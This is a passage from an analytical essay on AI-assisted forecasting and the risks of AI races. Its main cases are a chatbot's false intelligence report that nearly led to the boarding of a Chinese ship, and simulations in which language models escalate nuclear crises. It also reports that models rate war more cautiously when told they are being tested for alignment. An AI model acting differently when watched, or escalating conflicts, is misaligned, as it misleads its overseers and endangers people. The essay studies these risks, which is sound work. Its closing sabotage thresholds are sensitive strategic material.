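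The advisory board thought the danger was serious. It cited signs that Soviet forces had taken unusual steps, such as grounding aircraft so that more would be ready for combat and placing some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of American air force intelligence in Europe, saw some of this activity and advised against raising the American alert. The board thought this was the right choice, but it believed officers had acted on instinct, without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be. It concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger.

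The board also criticised American analysts. In May 1984 a joint intelligence estimate had found that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and it explained much of their alarm as propaganda. The board considered that judgement overconfident. If the board was right, the analysts had dismissed some real Soviet fear of an attack that Washington wasn't planning, so each government had misread the other.

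Others think the board exaggerated. Drawing on archives in former Soviet-bloc countries, Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still far from fully working in 1983. NATO held such exercises every autumn. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported no preparations for a real attack. Historians have found no record of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, discussing Able Archer as an emergency.

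Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being close to war. Loading bombs onto aircraft is a precaution that a government might take even if it put the chance of an attack at 1%, so the alert does not show that Soviet leaders expected one. The absence of Politburo records doesn't show that they were calm either, because Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and may have dealt with such matters from hospital. There is fairly good evidence that the Soviet military took a real precaution, but only weak evidence that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike. Still, a precaution can be dangerous if the other side sees it and responds in kind, as a less cautious officer than Perroots might have done.

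The Soviet fear ended without any evidence equivalent to the Corona pictures. Gordievsky's reports reached London and then Washington, and in January 1984 President Reagan gave a noticeably softer speech about the Soviet Union. Andropov died the next month, and relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. RYAN continued after the fear that led to it had ended, and East German files contain its regular reports into 1989.

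### The Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which reached US forces in spring 2026 during the war with Iran, was a much simpler error. It concerned a present fact and was not a forecast. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

CNN's sources traced the claim to an analyst at a special operations command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the Pacific special operations headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

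That second step may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that the familiar format made a chatbot's answer look like ordinary finished intelligence. A reader had no obvious reason to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo. The KGB's officers knew how weak their own reports were, but the American forces preparing to board the ship apparently didn't know that a chatbot was involved.

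Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The boarding did not go ahead. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

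The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the account. It didn't answer CNN before publication. A defence official later told Europa Press that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, and that it remained committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously and using new technology responsibly (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). On the day the story appeared, President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House, accusing them of false reporting, but he didn't mention this story. China had not commented by the next day, and it was unclear whether Beijing had known about the planned boarding.

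One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded with a protest or sanctions rather than force. The claim that aircraft took off because of an unchecked chatbot answer is better supported, since several sources agree on it, though they are also anonymous.

The case also gives no error rate. The public heard about this report because it nearly caused a disaster, but didn't hear about AI-assisted reports that were correct or wrong about something minor. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) relays claims by CNN's sources that similar errors have happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gives no number. Experiments are a better way to measure how often people accept a machine's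 answer without checking it.

Competition with China is part of the reason the analyst had access to such tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, and officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, reports that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying the output. If the rush to adopt AI led to less checking, the episode was itself a small example of racing. Shen Yi, a specialist in internet governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns of the risks of putting speed before verification in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper has an obvious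 interest in an American embarrassment, but CNN's sources raised the same concern.

### What corrected each error, and when

| | Missile gap | RYAN | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The Soviets would soon have hundreds of ICBMs | The West might be preparing a surprise attack | The ship carried nuclear weapon parts |
| What corrected it | Satellite pictures, with help from a spy | Probably new leaders and better relations | A closer look at the report and its source |
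| How long that took | About three years | Several years, with no clear end | Not public, but probably days or weeks |
| What had happened by then | The United States had sped up its missile programmes | Soviet forces had gone on higher alert | Troops were ready to board |

Even a mistake that is corrected quickly can be dangerous, because what matters is whether a government has time to check a claim before it does something it can't reverse. The belief in a missile gap lasted about three years, but a missile programme also takes years, and Congress could in principle have cut it back once the satellite pictures arrived. The mistake about the ship probably lasted far less time, but it was discovered very shortly before the boarding.

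In an AI race, the time a government has to discover that it has misread a rival would depend on the decision it made. If it starts a crash programme because of a false estimate, it has months or years to discover the mistake, though the rival may have started its own programme by then. If it sabotages a rival's data centre because of a false warning, it may have only hours to discover the mistake.

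The ship was the easiest case to correct because someone could check its cargo against the manifest. If the officials had missed the error, the boarding party would have found it in the hold, but by then the mistake would have done much more harm. The missile gap was harder to correct, but missile bases are large and stay in one place, so enough photographs could show how many there were. Intentions were the hardest to check, because the KGB could have watched windows in London for another decade without finding proof that nobody planned to attack.

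A forecast would have been harder to check than the claim about the cargo. If the report had instead given a 70% chance that China would ship nuclear parts to Iran within six months, searching one ship and finding nothing would not have shown that the forecast was wrong. Similarly, no single outcome is enough to test RAND's 20% figure for Iran.

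## Do officials trust machine advice too much, and does it favour escalation?

Experiments don't show that officials routinely defer to machines. American cadets followed some wrong advice from an AI, but less often than the public did, and Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from a person rather than a machine. It is also unclear whether machine advice favours escalation. Language models that play national leaders often escalate, but playing a leader is a different task from estimating a probability. When the same models forecast a rival's next move, they sometimes predicted too much escalation and sometimes too little.

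### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could switch their answers.

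Horowitz and Kahn varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst;
- whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still being tested;
- whether the advice was right or wrong.

Those choices make eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no advice.

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time after advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while people who know more also know the technology's limits.

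These differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Many participants also had little skill to rely on. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. An official who reads a forecast about a rival's secret AI programme may similarly have no independent way to tell whether it is right.

Future officers did better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. (The headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count rounds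 in which the advice was right.)

The cadets were better at recognising aircraft (they got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the public), but the gap remained after adjusting for this. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may timing, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when far more people had used AI.

Even occasional deference to a machine matters when most of its warnings are false. The coup detector described earlier raises 495 false alarms for every 90 correct warnings. If officials acted on false alarms as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, they would act on about 41 of them. At the public's rate, they would act on about 90, equal to the number of correct warnings. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials would probably check a coup warning more carefully than a picture on a ten-second timer.

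More accurate machines could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An official who has watched a machine forecast hundreds of elections and trade votes well may no longer check its forecast about a secret laboratory, even though that record is little evidence of how accurate it will be on such a question.

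### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

It is unclear how common this is. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is almost certainly too high. It is meant to cover only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of those trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count nearly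 all of them, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, provides stronger evidence of distrust. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when many civilians might die. The study found no automation bias.

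This shows that participants trusted the software less, but not that they were wrong to. An officer who demands more of a machine than of a colleague before a deadly strike may be sensibly allowing for errors that nobody understands yet. The participants also knew they were in a study. Press reports from the war in Gaza described operators approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, which suggests too much trust. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, an organisation's rules can matter more than its operators' biases.

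Senior officers' trust seems to depend on what the software is for. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was under international regulation and some human control. Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than to strikes, so these officers might accept it fairly readily. But the survey measured stated trust in hypothetical systems, and officers may behave differently when given a real forecast.

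### Forecasting together

The US government's Hybrid Forecasting Competition was the largest test of people and software forecasting world events together. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes one entry, SAGE, whose 1,085 users forecast 398 events over eight months. SAGE showed users forecasts from statistical models, then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group of people who had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who could see the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data, so at least some people use such forecasts well.

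Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, reused 52 questions from the competition to test a simpler method. A person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

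*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover the cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. In the table's example, people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%.

| Method | Accuracy | People needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 78% | 2.4 |
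| Machine alone | 80% | 0 |
| Person and machine, with a tie-break | 83% | 1.4 |

(The majority vote needs fewer than three people on average because the third only votes if the first two disagree.)

On real data, the method beat the three-person vote on both the competition's questions and 422 questions from ForecastBench. It needed 28% fewer human judgements on the competition's questions. It also beat votes among 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the combined method on both sets of forecasting questions and on four other sets about subjects such as skin cancer. If people in the example were right only 60% of the time, the combined method would be right 74% of the time, well below the machine's 80%, because the second person would too often overrule the machine when it was correct. Berger and colleagues also cite a review of many experiments which found that people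 and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

Governments may still have good reason to keep people in the process. The people in these datasets worked mostly from the same public information as the machine, while an intelligence analyst may have a secret report that the machine wasn't given. A person can also notice a planted news story. Human judgement should add most on questions where the analyst has information the machine lacks, and least on routine questions about public events.

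An agency could find out which questions those are by having each analyst record a forecast, look at the machine's, and then record a second one. Scoring all three would show whether seeing the machine's forecast improved the analyst's, and whether the analyst's second forecast was better than the machine's. It would also measure automation bias among the agency's own analysts, using forecasts instead of pictures of aircraft.

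### Simulated nuclear crises

Worries that machine advice favours escalation come mainly from simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tested showed some escalation, including arms races. Those models are now several generations old.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. Every turn had the same steps:

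1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose what to do, which could be something else. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne had scored these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models did not see the scores. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side affected knew this had happened.

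| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats of strategic attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average size of error in forecasting opponent's action | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |
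| Average direction of error | 6 points too aggressive | 55 points too aggressive | 43 points too restrained |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but this may overstate how often models fired a weapon. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic attack (850) above using tactical weapons (450), so a model that went straight to the threat seems to count as having used them. In one game, Claude chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

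Still, no model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. Deadlines also seemed to encourage escalation. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

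The forecasts are the part of this experiment closest to what a machine forecaster does. An error of 85 points is roughly the gap between returning to the starting position (0) and major conventional operations (80). Forecasts with that error are fairly accurate on a scale of up to 1,000, though a rule such as "the opponent will repeat its last move" might have done as well. The largest errors came near deadlines. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

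Payne's second example is less convincing. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated threats might hide a real strike, but it forecast only another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast of its opponent's decision was close to right, and nobody could have forecast the accident.

### Recommending, playing and forecasting

A model that often chooses nuclear weapons in a game may still underestimate the chance that a real government will use them. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons under pressure, yet it tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. A forecaster with that fault would give a government too little warning. Gemini made the opposite error, which could lead to false alarms. An agency therefore has to measure on real forecasts whether each system overestimates or underestimates escalation,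 because it can't infer this from how the same model plays.

The design of the games may also have encouraged escalation. Each game had to end with a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. The instructions for one group of scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had an unpredictable, risk-taking character. Yet when GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. No humans played the same games, so it is hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but it too used older models.

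Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how much a model favours escalation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 21. When Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score dropped, and the average fell to 7. A government may therefore see more restraint from a model in an obvious safety test than in actual use. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, reports that all eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, and that escalation fell sharply after a prompt that emphasised norms.

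Chupilkin's experiment also shows how a forecast can influence a recommendation. The models received analysts' forecasts of the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost, each rated "low" or "high". Without the extra sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. If an agency used one system to forecast success and another to recommend a policy, an overconfident forecast could lead to a more aggressive recommendation even if neither system had a general bias towards war.

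CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested what seven models recommended in 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did, so the choice of model could change the advice a government gets. The models also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. All seven models are now out of date. The benchmark tested recommendations rather than forecasts, but an official who asks a chatbot "what would Beijing do here?" may get an answer that mixes what China should do with what it will do.

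Researchers at RAND argue that leaders and institutions usually restrain escalation. If they are right, an aggressive recommendation would still have to get past officials who fear a war and organisations that are slow to start one. General Perroots' decision not to raise the American alert in 1983 and the last-minute check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship both fit this argument. But the historical record may make human restraint look more reliable than it is. As Payne points out, no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use, so nobody has seen the conditions under which restraint fails.

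The argument is also weaker for an AI race than for a military crisis. Leaders know that an air strike could start a war, but they may see a larger AI budget or a shorter safety test as ordinary policy. They might therefore hesitate less than they would before a strike, and could act much more readily on a mistaken forecast of a rival's progress.

### How to present a forecast

The form of a forecast affects what officials do with it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether national security professionals respond differently to numbers and to words such as "likely". Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. This is encouraging for the use of machine forecasts, which are already numerical. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves,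 using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

Explaining a recommendation can increase trust in it. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human officers. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice. More thoughtful evaluation would be valuable if it helped officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, but greater trust alone doesn't show that it did, since a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong forecast as easily as for a right one.

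West Point cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%), whether it was a person or an AI. The comparison group from the public barely reacted to the label. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the label was unrelated to the quality of the advice, which was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. The result shows that officers will act on a claim of reliability, so an agency has to make sure the claim is true for the kind of question at hand. A label such as "Brier score of 0.11 on 300 questions about elections and trade; no scored questions about secret programmes" would be more useful than "extensively tested".

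No published experiments seem to test whether officials make better decisions when a machine forecast comes with a range or a dissenting view. Most systems already draft several forecasts, so providing either would take little extra work. In the WorldAtlas example, the average was 57%, but an official who also saw the 28% run and its point about the maps could have checked the one fact that mattered. However, an official who wants a particular answer might pick the run that supports it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officials old forecasts with known outcomes, showing the dissenting run to only one group, and counting how often each group was misled.

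## Does knowing more about a rival slow a race or speed it up?

Knowing more about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In formal models, openness about capabilities is most dangerous when two states learn that they are nearly level and expect a small lead to decide the race. Openness helps when luck plays a larger part, because a state that is behind has less reason to gamble. A false alarm from a forecast can also make a state race against a rival that was holding back. But a state that would otherwise race out of fear may hold back if it has a good enough forecaster.

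### A race in which the strongest always wins

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

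A team values building a working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The team that is behind therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

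*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can afford complete safety.

The table shows the risk of disaster that the model's formulas give for two teams, depending on what they know. A larger *µ* makes capability matter more, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

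| *µ* | Enmity | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win even if it is careful. A disaster then happens only if the winner is weak, which means both teams were weak. When capabilities are public, a disaster can happen whenever the teams are close in capability, and if *µ* is large, that is more likely than both being weak.

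The last row of the table shows that with an enmity of 0.5, public capabilities are safer than private ones. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the danger increases the more the teams know is therefore too strong, though they acknowledge this exception when they discuss their results.

### A race in which luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let the weaker side win sometimes. They study two states. If one state's score is higher than the other's by some lead, it wins with probability

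1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the result is the 2013 model.

They compare the same three situations:

- Hidden information, where neither state knows even its own capability, is never riskier than private information.
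- Private information, where each state knows only its own capability, is safer than public information if the race is highly decisive.
- Public information is safer than private information if the race is less decisive. In their main simulation, the switch comes when *m* is about 6.

The two papers therefore differ because of one assumption in the earlier paper, that the higher score always wins. When luck matters, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Private information also creates a danger that the earlier model leaves out, because a weak state that takes risks with safety may get lucky and win.

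Solving the model's equations for public information shows how much decisiveness matters. Two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), or 1 if that is lower. The table uses an enmity of 0.9 and compares equal states with a pair in which the leader is ahead by 1, which is as much as it would give up by choosing complete safety.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Risk of disaster, equal states | Risk of disaster, leader ahead by 1 |
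|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

Learning that a race is close does no harm when decisiveness is low, but is disastrous when it is high. Openness can still add little risk on average, because not every pair of rivals is close. With the main simulation's settings and unlimited decisiveness, the risk is 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private.

The historical evidence is only illustrative, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose cases to fit the model. They treat the missile gap as a case in which a large gap was hidden, so the side that was actually ahead raced. Their example of a small, publicly visible gap is the space race. After Sputnik, the United States gave its delayed satellite project priority and reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it fits the model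 only loosely because it had no close competitor.

Better information about a rival may also come too late to slow a race, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Yet according to a history by Daniel Ellsberg that the 2023 paper cites, the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

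The danger the model predicts in close, decisive races may well apply to AI. American and Chinese AI systems were almost level on one index by October 2026. Decisiveness is harder to judge, but it should be high when developers know which investments produce results. Miles Brundage argues that more computing power and data have reliably produced better AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If so, an accurate public measure of the gap between the two countries could encourage both governments to cut safety tests.

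Enmity may be lower than racing governments assume. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even a large AI lead would not let a state safely invade or disarm a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also argues that building human-level AI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three information cases. A forecast that losing would be survivable could therefore do more good than a precise estimate of who is ahead.

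In both models, information is exact and each side knows what the other knows, but a machine forecaster gives one government an estimate that may be wrong and that the rival often doesn't know about.

### One forecaster, two effects

A simpler example can include those errors. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. For the state that buys the forecaster, the outcome is worth 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone.

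Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better if *p* is above 0.5. The state believes *p* is 0.6, so without a forecaster it holds back.

The forecaster detects 80% of rivals that are racing and raises a false alarm about 30% of those that are holding back. Out of 100 rivals, 60 hold back and 40 race, so it gives 18 false alarms and 32 correct ones. After an alarm, the probability that the rival is holding back is 18/50, or 0.36, and the state races. Without an alarm, that probability is 42/50, or 0.84, and the state holds back.

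| Outcome | Value to the state | Without the forecaster | With the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 60% | 42% |
| State races alone | 2 | 0% | 18% |
| Both race | 1 | 0% | 32% |
| State holds back alone | 0 | 40% | 8% |
| **Average value** | | **1.80** | **1.94** |

The state has good reason to buy the forecaster, which raises the state's average result from 1.80 to 1.94. But the average result for a rival with the same payoffs falls from 2.60 to 1.74. Mutual restraint falls from 60% to 42% of cases, entirely because of false alarms. Even a perfect forecaster could not raise mutual restraint above 60% unless the rival changed its behaviour, because the state already held back every time without one.

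Suppose that holding back alone is worth −4 rather than 0, perhaps because the state fears that a victorious rival would dominate it. Holding back is then worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds *p* + 1 only if *p* is above 0.83. When *p* is 0.6, the state races if it has no forecaster. With the forecaster, it still races after an alarm, but if there is no alarm, *p* rises to 0.84 and the state holds back. The chance that both states hold back rises from 0% to 42%.

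The same forecaster thus causes a state that was inclined to trust its rival to race, and allows a less trusting state to hold back. That restraint is fragile here, because 0.84 is barely above the threshold. If the forecaster detected less than 79% of racing rivals instead of 80%, the less trusting state would race with or without an alarm. No agency could measure a detection rate for secret programmes that precisely.

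A forecast of the rival's choice matters only if the state would respond differently to a rival that races than to one that holds back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. The original example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the value of racing while the rival holds back rises from 2 to 4. Racing is then worth 1 more than holding back at every value of *p*, so no forecast could change the decision.

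Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the type of game states face depends on how much their governments fear losing control of AI. They give each state a choice between pausing and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race if their fear of catastrophe is low and pause if it is high. If it is in between, they may face a trust problem like the one in the example, where each would pause if it were confident that the other would too. Near-equality between the states makes racing more likely, as does certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

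Some of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the claim that the type of game can change doesn't depend on supporting a ban. The claim also implies that a forecaster can affect a race without estimating anything about the rival. A forecast could push governments towards racing if it convinces them that superintelligence is achievable soon, or towards a pause if it convinces them to expect disaster.

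### If the rival knows about the forecaster

So far, the rival has held back 60% of the time regardless of what the state does. A rival that knows about the forecaster will consider how likely each choice is to set off an alarm. If it holds back, there is a 30% chance that a false alarm makes the state race. If it races, there is an 80% chance that the state finds out and races too.

A rival with the original payoffs still prefers to hold back, which is worth 2.1 to it, against 1.2 for racing. But if holding back alone is worth −4 to the rival, the false alarms become too dangerous:

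- Holding back is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4, or 0.9.
- Racing is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.2.

Suppose the state has the original payoffs, 40% of possible rivals would race whatever happened, and the other 60% have these harsher payoffs. Without the forecaster, the state always holds back, so the 60% do too. With the forecaster, the 60% race because they fear a false alarm, and the state then races too. Its average payoff falls from 1.80 to 1. It would be better off giving up the forecaster, provided rivals could see that it had done so.

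*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves a general version of this point. In some games, a well-informed AI adviser makes the side it advises worse off, because the opponent knows about the adviser and changes its behaviour. The adviser could avoid this harm by committing in advance to say nothing useful, but a mere promise would not be credible, because once the adviser has the information it has a reason to share it. A government would have the same difficulty persuading a rival that it ignores its own forecasts.

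Anticipation also undermines the good result in the second version of the example. If both states have the harsher payoffs, the rival again prefers to race, so the state can no longer rely on it to hold back 60% of the time. Cutting false alarms from 30% to 25% would solve this. Better detection would not, because even with 100% detection, racing would be worth 1 and holding back only 0.9. An agency that wants its forecaster to encourage restraint should therefore care more about reducing false alarms than about catching every programme.

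### When to sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres. It argues that MAIM would be stable only if each side could both see and sabotage the other's work.

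A government considering sabotage needs to estimate *q*, the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, *w* the probability that sabotage prevents it, and *K* the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

*q* > *K* / (*w* × *L*)

If the loss is 100, sabotage works half the time, and a missile strike has an expected downside of 20, the threshold is 40%. A secret cyberattack with an expected downside of 5 lowers the threshold to 10%.

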